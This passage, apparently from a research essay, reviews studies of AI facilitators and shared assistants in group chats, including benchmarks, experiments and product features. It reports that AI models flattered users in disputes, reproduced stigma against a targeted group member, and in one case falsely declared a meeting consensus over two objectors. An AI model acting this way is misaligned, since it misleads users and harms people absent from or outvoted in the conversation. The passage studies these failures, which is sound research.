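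The hiring facilitator also had the advantage of instructions that named the private attributes members held, such as teaching or funding, though not the ratings. The public version's instructions covered all three members, and each private version's covered the member it served. The facilitator could therefore ask members about the attributes they held, whereas the AI in the city task had no information about what anyone might know. An AI in an ordinary meeting could perhaps guess what people know from their job titles, but it would rarely have a complete list.

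Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator succeeded because it targeted three known problems and chose when to intervene. Fixed timing may well have hurt in the city task, where some participants complained that messages were repetitive and broke the flow of discussion. The devil's advocate is meant to counter early agreement, the main danger when every member starts with the same favourite. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which techniques of this kind improved group decisions. But every group with the AI could receive all three interventions, so the experiment cannot show which helped. A devil's advocate might also help less than hoped in the city task, because the AI can argue only from facts that members have mentioned.

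GPT-5 may simply have written better messages than GPT-4o. Neither experiment ran both models with the same instructions or varied the rule, the timing or the AI's knowledge separately. A useful next experiment would put the adaptive facilitator into the city task and then remove its features one at a time. Alsobay and colleagues have released their chat platform and data, which should make this easier. Córdova and colleagues propose testing groups whose members all initially favour the same wrong option. For now, the 24-point gain is good evidence about groups that begin divided and have a clear rule for choosing, but much weaker evidence about groups that begin in agreement.

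### Why groups misjudge how well they did

Psychologists knew long before AI facilitators existed that groups are poor judges of their own work. Jourden and Heath (1993), in *The Group Performance Illusion*, had students build the tallest tower they could from newspaper and masking tape, either alone or in groups of three. On average, groups believed they had done better than 59% of other groups, while individuals believed they had done better than 42% of other individuals. Accurate ratings would average about 50% for both. The groups overrated themselves even though the students could see one another's towers as they worked.

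In a later experiment with analytical problems, members of four-person groups rated their group's performance separately, so they had no need to be polite. Higher ratings went with worse performance (a correlation of −0.40). With only about two dozen observations, this could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that better groups received higher ratings. Members' opinions had changed little a week later.

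People thinking up ideas alone notice every time they get stuck, but working in a group can hide these failures because someone else is usually talking. *The illusion of group productivity* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2005) reports three studies in which people experienced fewer failures in groups, which helped to explain why they were more satisfied. Conditions that changed how often people failed also changed their satisfaction. According to The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, members may also later mistake other people's ideas for their own. An AI that keeps posting summaries could strengthen the feeling of steady progress, although it did not raise people's ratings of their group in either of the 2026 experiments.

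Discussion also makes people surer of their answers. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, traced much of this to having to explain one's choices to others. A facilitator that asks members for reasons might therefore raise their confidence whether their answer is right or wrong. That confidence can make a group less accurate. In research by Julia Minson, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, pairs would have made significantly more accurate estimates if they had given more weight to outside opinions. A group with the same habit could dismiss an AI that challenges a wrong answer.

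Groups that perform better sometimes rate their own work lower. In a 2009 experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, three members of the same fraternity or sorority tried to work out who had committed a murder. After five minutes, a fourth person joined them, from the same house or a different one. Groups joined by an outsider were more likely to name the right suspect but less confident in their decision, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why Diverse Teams Are Smarter* (2016). They also felt they had worked together less effectively, according to BYU News' *Hire a Dwight Schrute for a better-performing team*.

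The outsiders did not necessarily know anything new or argue harder. Liljenquist's explanation is that members felt awkward when they found themselves siding with an outsider against their friends, so they made more effort to justify their position, and the whole group examined the evidence more carefully.

A developer who trained a facilitator on ratings from such groups would teach it to avoid the friction that accompanied better decisions. But friction doesn't guarantee careful thought. Participants found the GPT-4o facilitator more distracting than a human one, and its groups chose no better, so complaints about an AI that interrupts still deserve attention. Liljenquist recommends that managers tell teams beforehand that this kind of discomfort can improve their results. An organiser could do the same before introducing an AI devil's advocate, then check whether the group's decisions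 improved enough to justify the discomfort.

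## Differences between members that an average hides

Even when an AI's interruptions are worth some discomfort, one member may bear most of it while the group's average rating rises. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this. In one condition of the experiment, an AI anonymously passed on the views of a junior member who disagreed with three seniors. The average rating for support from teammates rose from 5.12 out of 7 without an AI to 5.21 with it. Seniors' ratings rose from 5.43 to 5.72, while juniors' fell from 4.21 to 3.67.

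### One junior and three seniors

The experiment placed 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four and randomly assigned one member of each group to play the junior. Each group used a text chat to decide whom a fictional company should promote to team leader and which contractor it should hire. Seniors were told to protect the company's stability and juniors were told to prove their worth with a bold choice, so they usually preferred different options. Juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them, although everyone received the same amount.

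Each group made one decision without an AI and the other with one of two AI designs, with 12 groups trying each. In the counterargument design, GPT-4o posted after every eight messages, acknowledging what seemed to be the majority view and gently questioning it. The relay design did this too, but the junior could also write privately to the AI, which reworded the junior's points and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell which of the AI's messages came from the junior. Lee and colleagues expected this anonymity to make juniors feel safer.

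| Average rating (1–7) | Members | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | Juniors | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| | Seniors | 5.78 | 6.17 | 5.81 |
| | All | 5.40 | 5.65 | 5.15 |
| Satisfied with the process | Juniors | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| | Seniors | 5.40 | 5.83 | 5.36 |
| | All | 5.00 | 5.60 | 4.75 |
| Influenced the outcome | Juniors | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
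| | Seniors | 5.58 | 5.92 | 5.83 |
| | All | 5.07 | 5.46 | 4.98 |

With the counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, and seniors' ratings rose too. But juniors felt no more comfortable expressing their opinions, even though the whole group's average comfort rose.

With the relay, juniors gave lower ratings on all three questions, while seniors' ratings hardly changed or rose slightly. The overall averages fell so little that a developer might have ignored the change. For influence, the overall average fell by 0.09 points, while the average among juniors fell by 1.12.

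The developer could have chosen the wrong design by relying on average ratings of the AI. Average satisfaction with its help was 3.79 for counterarguments and 3.92 for the relay. Seniors rated the relay higher than counterarguments (4.22 to 3.72), but juniors rated it lower (3.00 to 4.00). Comparing the designs by their less satisfied role, much as a welfare rule based on the minimum does, would have favoured counterarguments, 3.72 to 3.00.

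### Why the relay disappointed juniors

In interviews, seniors said they had given the AI's messages little weight because it wasn't a person. This mattered less to juniors when the arguments were the AI's own. When the AI relayed a junior's argument, she could watch the group ignore it without being able to say it was hers. One junior had hoped the AI would win more recognition for her opinion and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

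The AI's own counterarguments may have made this worse. They were meant to disguise the junior's messages, but seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, and some came to see it as merely contrarian. The junior's sincere objections then came from a source that seemed to object to everything. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, warns that powerful members may also argue against an AI's messages to reinforce their own position.

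The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn. One found the AI's wording too formal, and another wondered who would be responsible if its message changed the decision.

Juniors wrote more with the relay, averaging 709 characters against 578 without an AI, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They sent about 15 messages either way. Seniors also wrote more, so the juniors' share of the text rose only from about 26% to 28%. An equal share would be 25%, so participation was already well balanced without an AI. Juniors in that condition still felt much less influential than seniors, an inequality that word counts would have missed.

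Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time, and Lee and Lee conclude that neither kind of AI support was enough to shift the outcome. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether any group decided better, and there is no measured improvement in the decisions to weigh against the juniors' worse experience with the relay.

### How much twelve juniors can show

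Only 12 juniors tried each design, and their ratings varied widely. In a simple comparison between the two sets of juniors, satisfaction with the process was 2.0 points lower with the relay than with counterarguments, with a margin of error of about 1.3. For comfort in expressing opinions, the difference was 0.9 points, with a margin of about 1.6. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in satisfaction but could explain the gap in comfort.

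Using a more sensitive analysis that accounts for each person's ratings without an AI, Lee and colleagues estimated that the relay lowered juniors' comfort by 1.4 points, with a margin of about 0.6. The true margin for juniors may be wider, because the analysis uses one estimate of random variation for both roles, but juniors' ratings without an AI varied almost twice as much as seniors'.

The results give good reason not to assume that anonymity protects a junior member, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the harm. The balance could also differ in a workplace where someone might lose their job for disagreeing openly. Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors approve the AI's wording and choose when it posts, and asking everyone to respond to its objections before a vote. These changes address the complaints from the interviews, but the experiment didn't test them.

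### A disagreeable teammate among equals

In the Korean groups, an AI that questioned the majority meant the junior member was not alone in disagreeing. Disagreement from an AI can be less welcome in a group of equals. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 905 people in teams of three, some of which included one or two AI teammates. Each AI either encouraged people and sought consensus (supportive) or challenged their assumptions (contrarian).

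The researchers waited until the end to tell participants that a teammate might have been an AI. Participants correctly identified 31% of AI teammates but mistook 28% of human teammates for AIs, so they could barely tell the difference.

Each person did a task alone, discussed it with the team for ten minutes and then did it alone again. Some invented a film plot, and others considered whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash. The rest imagined a crash landing in a freezing wilderness and ranked the salvaged items by survival value. The researchers scored these rankings against an expert ranking.

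The table covers teams of two or more people and gives results in standard deviations above or below the average for the whole experiment. Psychological safety is how safe people felt speaking up and taking risks in the team. Outside raters scored the discussions. Improvement compares each person's work before and after.

| Task | Team | Psychological safety | Discussion quality | Individual improvement |
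|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot | Three people | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| | Two people, supportive AI | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| | Two people, contrarian AI | −0.48 | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Ethical dilemma | Three people | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| | Two people, supportive AI | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| | Two people, contrarian AI | −0.09 | −0.47 | −0.14 |
| Survival ranking | Three people | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.39 |
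| | Two people, supportive AI | 0.18 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| | Two people, contrarian AI | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

The contrarian AI did the most harm in the film task, where people working with it felt less safe and had worse discussions than people in all-human teams. Their own plots and their answers to the ethical dilemma improved no more than they did in all-human teams, so the AI brought no measured benefit on two of the three tasks.

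The survival task was the exception. People in teams with one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers didn't score a joint ranking, so this result shows only what individuals gained from the discussion.

Disagreement may not have caused the improvement, though. People with two supportive AIs also improved significantly more than those in all-human teams, by 0.62 standard deviations. Average improvement was higher in all five kinds of team with an AI than in all-human teams, although the other three differences were not significant after the correction. The AIs may have helped by supplying useful information about surviving in the cold. Among teams with one AI, people did better with the contrarian version than the supportive one by 0.46 standard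 deviations, but this difference was not significant after the correction either.

In the survival task, outside raters scored the discussions of teams with one supportive AI much higher than those of teams with a contrarian one, although people in the contrarian teams improved more on average. The raters read the AI's messages along with everyone else's, so a supportive AI could have raised the score partly through its own writing.

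Tone is one possible reason people reacted worse to this AI than the Korean participants did to theirs. The Korean system began by agreeing and then asked a question, while the contrarian teammates used more negative and moralising language than people did. The Korean participants also knew that the objections came from an AI, whereas many of Yan and colleagues' participants probably thought they had a difficult human colleague. Only the Korean groups had a lone dissenter who stood to gain an ally. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, it's impossible to tell from them which difference mattered most.

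### Unfamiliar views that people welcomed

People don't always dislike an AI that brings in opposing views. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, compared two AIs in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One looked for common ground and suggested compromises. The other used a national survey of more than 12,000 people to identify a viewpoint that nobody in the group had expressed, then presented evidence-based arguments from that perspective.

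The participants were 16 master's students in four groups. Each group discussed two policies, compulsory home energy improvements and more offshore wind power, with a different AI for each. Participants were generally more satisfied with the AI that raised missing views, and said they learned more with it and better understood the reasons behind other opinions. They found the consensus-seeking AI better at identifying common ground.

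With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups became more extreme on average in the direction they already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start. With the other AI, most groups became more moderate.

These averages don't show what happened to the lone dissenter. Suppose four members rate their support for a policy from 1 to 7 and begin at 2, 2, 2 and 6, an average of 3. If the dissenter gives in and everyone ends at 2, the average falls to 2. It also falls to 2 if everyone moves down one point, to 1, 1, 1 and 5, which leaves the members as far apart as before. An organiser would need each person's ratings to know which had happened.

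The study had only four groups, and every discussion included an AI, so it can't establish that either AI caused these shifts. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive. A more moderate position also isn't necessarily a better one. Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that people will give lower ratings to any AI that challenges their group.

### Effects on the other person

Surveying only the person who uses an AI can miss benefits as well as harms. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example. In October 2022, the researchers recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired opponents on gun policy for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways to reword one person's messages, such as restating the other person's point, acknowledging it as legitimate or being more polite. That person could accept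 a suggestion, edit it or send the original, and accepted about two-thirds of the time.

When the AI assistant had made at least one suggestion, the conversation partners of the people who had it rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions about feeling understood and respected, but the people with the assistant did not. A developer who surveyed only the assistant's users would have missed this improvement.

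This difference is not surprising, because the suggestions were meant to make the partner feel understood. Partners may have been responding partly to expressions of understanding that the AI wrote and the other person only approved. But both people became more willing to respect their political opponents and let them express their views. Neither changed their position on guns more than people without an assistant did, and Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effects when they recontacted participants nearly three months later.

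A later experiment suggests that wording affects how people reply as well as how they feel. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary political messages on issues that mattered to the American and British public. Messages that gave reasons, used a better tone and showed willingness to compromise were about 1.6 to 2 times as likely to get a high-quality reply. People's political attitudes again stayed the same. A more considerate message can therefore get its writer a better reply, even if the writer doesn't rate the conversation more highly.

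When someone asks an AI about a quarrel, the other person isn't there to rate the response. Cheng and colleagues found in live chats that flattered users became less willing to make amends. They also ran an experiment in which 804 people imagined themselves as someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Participants read an AI response that either supported that person's conduct or agreed with the forum.

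People who read the supportive response rated themselves 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 1.5 points lower. They also rated the response's quality 9% higher. The effects on judgement and willingness to make amends were smaller in the live chats about people's own quarrels. This may be because people are harder to sway about events they remember, but the imagined disputes also differed in that readers had already found the person at fault.

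Cheng and colleagues found this kind of support common in 11 AI models they tested in 2025. When forum readers had judged someone to be in the wrong, an average of 51% of the models' responses still described that person as not at fault.

The harm to the other person is an inference, because the researchers measured what users intended to do, not whether they later apologised. But training on users' ratings alone would give a developer little reason to build the helpful rewording assistant and some reason to build the flattering adviser. In the gun-policy chats, the partner's experience improved while the user's rating stayed about the same. In the quarrels, the user's rating rose even though users became less inclined to apologise.

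Researchers can survey a chat partner, but they usually can't reach the other person in a quarrel that a user describes. Outside judges could assess whether the AI treated that person fairly, as the forum readers judged the users' conduct, but they would be an imperfect substitute because they would hear only the user's side.

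## One assistant shared by several users

When someone asks an AI about a quarrel, the other person isn't in the conversation. In a shared chat, everyone affected may be present and able to object, but the assistant can still treat them as one person.

### Several people in one slot

Chat formats usually distinguish three roles: "system" for the developer's instructions, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "user", which Paul, Ines and Ruth share.

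A model can read the names in front of the friends' messages and often works out correctly who wants what. Developers can train a model to put system instructions ahead of a user's, but Ruth and Paul have no separate roles to show that her instruction about money outranks his, or that he mustn't see a fact she sent privately. Paul could even type a line that looks as if Ruth had written it.

Changing how speakers are labeled doesn't seem to solve this. Yang and colleagues compared a phrase such as "Ruth says", a name followed by a colon, and formal tags around each person's text. The choice made little difference to how well models protected private information. The researchers couldn't test a separate role for each member because the services they used didn't offer one.

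### Whose request comes first

Yang and colleagues write the weighted sum of the members' interests as a formula and add rules to it. The assistant should choose the action a with the highest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

from among the actions that the group's rules allow. Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. A rule of precedence forbids the assistant to satisfy one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. A rule of access forbids it to reveal private information to anyone who isn't authorised to see it.

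Suppose Ruth sends the assistant her £150 limit in a private message. The friends have told it that Ruth, who is making the booking, makes the final decision on price. Paul then asks it to recommend somewhere. It could reply in three ways.

| Reply | Paul | Ines | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the hostel and mention Ruth's limit | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Recommend the hotel | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
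| Recommend the hostel without mentioning her limit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

With equal weights and no rules, the assistant would recommend the hostel and tell everyone about Ruth's budget, because Paul and Ines accept the hostel more happily once they know the reason. The access rule excludes that reply, which leaves the hotel with the highest total. The hotel costs more than Ruth will pay, so the precedence rule excludes it too. The assistant should therefore recommend the hostel without giving the reason, although that reply has the lowest total of the three. Without the rules, that reply would have the highest total only if Ruth's weight were more than three times that of Paul or Ines.

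The friends' rules determine the outcome here, and the formula can't show whether those rules are fair. If the friends had given Paul the final decision on price, the same procedure would have led to the hotel.

### What 26 models did with stated rules

Yang and colleagues turned this problem into a benchmark, Muses-Bench, with three tasks set in fictional workplaces.

In one task, users give the assistant conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order work on a new model to stop, while an engineer asks to continue it and to post updates on a personal blog. The assistant has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. The score for its choices, called F1, is twice the number of requests it rightly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If it should accept four requests and accepts five, of which three are right, it scores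 6/9, or 67 out of 100. Simple checks, such as whether a report stays under 100 words, measure how well it carried out the instructions.

In another task, the assistant guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Others try to gain access by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing secret, and the service score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

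The remaining task is to arrange a meeting. In half the cases everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask. The assistant succeeds if the final time suits everyone who has to attend.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
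| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |
| Median of all 26 models | 79.4 | 80.1 | 92.3 | 76.5 | 50.8 | 73.6 |

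Arranging meetings was the hardest task. The median model succeeded about half the time, and even GLM-5.3 failed one time in five. Success rates also fell as groups grew from two people towards 20.

Much of the difficulty comes from dealing with several people at once. Yang and colleagues reran the meeting task with the same participants and diaries, but with a single organiser who spoke for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models. When all availability was known from the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% with several speakers to 94% with one. However, an organiser who answers from diaries is also easier to deal with than six people who bargain, so having fewer speakers to track may not explain the whole gain.

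Other people's presence also changed how models treated each individual. GPT-5.2 served 60% of authorised people when attackers were in the same conversation and nearly all of them when each spoke to it alone. But it kept secrets better in a group, revealing them in about a third of conversations with a lone attacker and in none when authorised colleagues were also present. Privacy could also weaken over time. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

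In one failed attempt to schedule a meeting, Llama 3 70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Four accepted, Oliver offered later times instead, and Rupert said he had critical maintenance work and could only meet at 11:00 or 14:00. The model announced a consensus on 10:30, thanked Oliver for his flexibility and told Rupert that the time worked for him as well. The four who had accepted could honestly have given that message a thumbs up.

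High scores on Muses-Bench show that a model follows rules, not that it finds a fair compromise. Yang and colleagues fixed the users' weights and the rules for every task in advance. In the conflict task, the person with more authority wins no matter how much the others stand to lose. The meeting task gives people equal weights, but any time that all the required members can make counts as a success, even if some of them dislike it. The researchers leave weighing preferences without such rules to future work and warn that ranking people by seniority could reinforce existing power inequalities.

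Job titles can affect how a model applies a stated ranking of authority. In one test, the instructions gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. An assistant with this tendency could side with senior members even after a group had explicitly put a junior member in charge.

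Another language model played the users in the access and meeting tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real team would manage to arrange a meeting.

### Siding with the group against one of its members

Without a stated ranking, a model has to choose whose side to take. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SDARE-BENCH*, using conversations that involve stigma, which means devaluing someone for a characteristic such as an illness. With the help of language models, they wrote 1,138 messages from single users and 1,388 dialogues between four people, each ending with a request for advice or wording, and had eight models reply. For example, colleagues might ask for help writing a tactful message that moves a man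 with a history of mental illness off the front desk. The request is practical and polite, but a helpful reply could harm him.

When the model had only one user, its replies depended heavily on who that user was. It expressed the stigma in 69.0% of replies to users who expressed it themselves, compared with 12.8% of replies to users who were its target.

In a typical group dialogue, one person expressed the stigma, a second reinforced it, a third was its target and a fourth defended the target. In the ordinary group dialogues that contained stigma, 79.9% of the model's replies expressed it. Targets were therefore far less protected in a group than when they wrote to the model alone. The figure rose to 97.5% in a further set of dialogues, where two more people who agreed with the stigma replaced the target and the defender. Replies that actively challenged the stigma were also rarer in groups,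 at 4.8% overall compared with 14.6% for single users.

Fong and colleagues suggest that the models were accommodating the user's perspective or the group's apparent practical goal. The difference between users who expressed stigma and users who were its targets fits that explanation well. The comparison between single users and groups is less clear, because the group dialogues were also longer and harder to follow. The share of replies with general quality problems rose from 2% to 20% in groups, so some of the models may have misread the dialogue as well as accommodated the users.

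The researchers used a trained classifier to judge most of the replies. It agreed with human experts on the presence of stigma about 91% of the time, and when they put harmless replies into 100 of the most hostile dialogues, it no longer detected any stigma. All eight models had publicly available weights, and some were small, so the rates of stigma may be lower for the strongest current assistants. A group could still be pleased with a stigmatizing reply because it helped with what most of them wanted, and in the dialogues where everyone agreed, the person it harmed wasn't there to rate it.

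### What the makers of shared assistants count

Companies have put shared assistants into real chats, but they have mostly published figures on activity or time saved. On 13 November 2025, OpenAI began a trial of group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), up to 20 people could share a conversation with the assistant, for example to plan a trip or find a restaurant that suited everyone. The company also suggested using it as an "impartial referee" in a friendly debate. A week later, OpenAI announced that early feedback had been positive and that it was opening the feature to users worldwide. It didn't say who had given the feedback or what they had been asked.

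Only ChatGPT's replies, not messages between people, counted towards usage limits. Each reply counted towards the limit of the person it answered, and that person's subscription determined which models were available. Two friends in the same chat could therefore get answers from different models. This is a workable way to bill people, but it treats each reply as a service to one member, even when the question concerns the whole group, such as where all 20 members should have dinner.

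Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) pointed out that group chats could bring OpenAI many new users if people invited friends who didn't yet use ChatGPT. Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its closing notice gave figures on how groups fared. From 9 July 2026, people could no longer create or join group chats, and existing ones were to become read-only. OpenAI said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it was ending the feature to simplify the product and apply what it learned to features that can serve more people.

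Anthropic launched its own shared assistant on 23 June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel of Slack, a workplace chat service. Everyone in the channel can give it tasks, see what it is doing and continue work that a colleague started. If the organisation allows it, Claude also follows up on unfinished matters without being asked. Anthropic bills the organisation for work in channels, so a reply doesn't have to be charged to any one member, and administrators can set a spending limit for each channel.

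This design makes every member a principal, someone whose instructions the assistant acts on. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, Jordan asks for a list of unfinished launch tasks, and Claude adds quotes from some suppliers when a colleague, Sam, tells it to. The example doesn't cover what Claude should do if Jordan wanted the quotes left out. One member's preferences can also become the channel's default. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* advises people to tell Claude what they liked about a result and what they would change, and Claude saves those comments for everyone in the channel. Other members can correct what it has saved if they notice it.

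When it launched Claude Tag, Anthropic reported that an internal version created 65% of its product team's code. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) reports time savings, such as cutting the legal review of a marketing document from a day or longer to 30 minutes. These may be large benefits to a company, but they are weaker evidence about whether a team agreed on what to do.

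In one of Todorova's examples, a sales representative asked for a simple document to show customers, and colleagues in the Slack thread disagreed about what was needed and whether the existing technical material was enough. Hema Thanki, a product marketer, asked Claude to write the requested document rather than try to resolve the disagreement. She had it ready for review 45 minutes later, after noticing that Claude had seen only part of the thread and that this had skewed the draft. Todorova measures the result by Thanki's time and doesn't report whether the colleagues who had doubted the need for the document changed their minds. The document may well have settled the matter, since people often find it easier to react to a draft than to argue in the abstract.

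The largest published increase in activity comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. *GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI characters that people can add to group chats and call on by name. During a deployment of more than 350 days, the company compared chats with and without the system. With it, message volume was 28.8% higher, people created 6.3% more groups, and the share of active groups was 4.0% higher.

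Meng and colleagues don't state whether the message count includes the agents' own messages, so people may have written fewer messages even though the total rose. Suppose a group used to send 100 messages a day and now sends 129. If the agents write 29 of them, people are writing as many as before, but if the agents write 40, people are writing only 89. Readership, which rose by 11.1%, is a safer measure of human interest because the researchers counted the people who viewed messages.

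More human messages wouldn't necessarily mean a better group either. The increase could come from quiet members joining in or from two people arguing, and a group that settles a question quickly may send fewer messages. Activity is a reasonable goal for GCAgent's main use, since 97% of its agents are for entertainment and companionship. Meng and colleagues also conclude that user satisfaction was high, but they report no survey of users. Their quality ratings are GPT-4o's scores of the agent's replies.

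### Replies that help one person and interrupt the rest

A private assistant can answer every message because its replies don't interrupt anyone else. In a group, a reply that helps the person who asked also interrupts the other members. Suppose an answer saves Ines two minutes of searching, and each of the others spends ten seconds reading it. In a group of five, the others lose 40 seconds in total, so the reply is worth sending. In a group of 20, they lose 190 seconds, which is 70 more than Ines saves. She would probably give the reply the same thumbs up in either group. Some of the others may want the answer too, so a shared assistant has to judge how many people a reply would help as well as how much.

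In ChatGPT's group chats, the model followed the conversation and decided when to reply, although anyone could summon it by name. Claude Tag originally made that decision with a small classifier that looked at one new message at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates why that wasn't enough with an example of two engineers working on the same fault. One posts a theory and the other posts relevant evidence. Neither asks for help, so a system that reads each message separately does nothing. The new version reads the messages together and starts an investigation.

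Since August 2026, Claude has chosen among replying in the channel, starting work in a separate thread, adding the message to an ongoing task, and staying silent. A thread makes interruptions less disruptive, since people who aren't interested can ignore it. Anthropic holds that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one". It grades Claude's choices on how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to answer. The company reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at deciding when to speak. It doesn't say how it calculated that figure or whether channel members found fewer replies unwelcome.

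According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, anyone in a channel can also tell Claude to reply only when mentioned, and the instruction applies to everyone until someone changes it. This protects the most irritated member, much as measuring group welfare by its worst-off member would, but it lets one person switch off unprompted help that the others valued.

How often researchers think an assistant should speak also affects how they score it. In *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built an assistant in which a small model decides whether to step in and a larger one writes the reply. To train and test the small model, they collected conversations from nearly 50 real group chats. GPT-4o marked where an assistant should intervene, and three people checked and corrected the test cases. The labels deliberately favour intervening too often so that the system misses fewer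 chances to help. The larger model can then hold back.

On the timing test, the best small model was right 83.4% of the time and people 86.4%. GPT-4o, given only written instructions, was right 58.0% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing. Shen and colleagues think this is because large models are cautious and intervene less than the test requires. A group that wanted a quieter assistant might have considered many of GPT-4o's silences correct.

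### How users rated an assistant that joins in

The researchers then tried the assistant with 30 people. Groups of five discussed subjects such as sport, their studies or whether AI is good for humanity, and all 30 later talked in one channel. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than 70% found the assistant's contributions helpful and accurate, 64% thought it joined in at the right moments, and 61% would recommend it. Only 9% felt any discomfort.

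Some of these ratings do help with design. In a separate comparison, participants rated the assistant's timing 4.38 out of 5 with the small model and 3.11 without it. People evidently notice when an assistant interrupts at the wrong moment, as they did in the charity experiment.

But the questionnaire counts individuals, and a small share of uncomfortable individuals can affect many groups. If 9% of people feel uncomfortable with an assistant and are spread at random, about 38% of groups of five and 85% of groups of 20 will contain at least one of them. An organiser who wants everyone to be able to speak freely would care more about those group figures than the 9%.

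Every group in the study also had a chatbot, so there was no ordinary conversation for comparison. Shen and colleagues didn't measure whether the people debating AI came closer to agreement, or whether those discussing their studies learned anything.

### Who gets to rate a shared assistant

Companies have published little about how they collect feedback in group products. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if someone rates a response, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if that person has opted out of training. In a group chat, that includes other people's messages. OpenAI's launch announcement and closing notice for group chats don't mention ratings, so it is unclear from these documents whether one member's thumbs up could have let OpenAI train on everyone's messages, or whether the company consulted the other members.

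By default, Anthropic doesn't train on customers' conversations in its business products. Its policy *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception when people send feedback, for example with a thumbs-up button, and *Managing User Feedback Settings on Claude for Work* explains that an organisation's owners can turn those buttons off. Neither policy describes how ratings would work in a shared channel. Anthropic's guide to how long it keeps Claude Tag's data treats an emoji reaction or a button click as a sign that a session is still in use, but doesn't describe treating reactions as ratings. Anthropic's guides to how Claude Tag works and when it replies don't mention asking a channel's members to rate it.

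Dust and Credal, two smaller companies that supply AI agents to workplaces, give more detail. Dust's *Agent feedback reactions in Slack* (2025) announced thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an agent's replies, so people can rate them without leaving the chat. Credal's *Feedback* describes similar buttons and an optional setting that gives an agent its own well-rated answers as examples for similar questions. Neither company mentions asking others in the channel whether they agree with a rating. If the friends used an agent with Credal's setting, Paul's thumbs up for the seaside hotel could lead the agent to use that answer as an example when Ruth next asks for a weekend away.

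## Measuring group results and training for them

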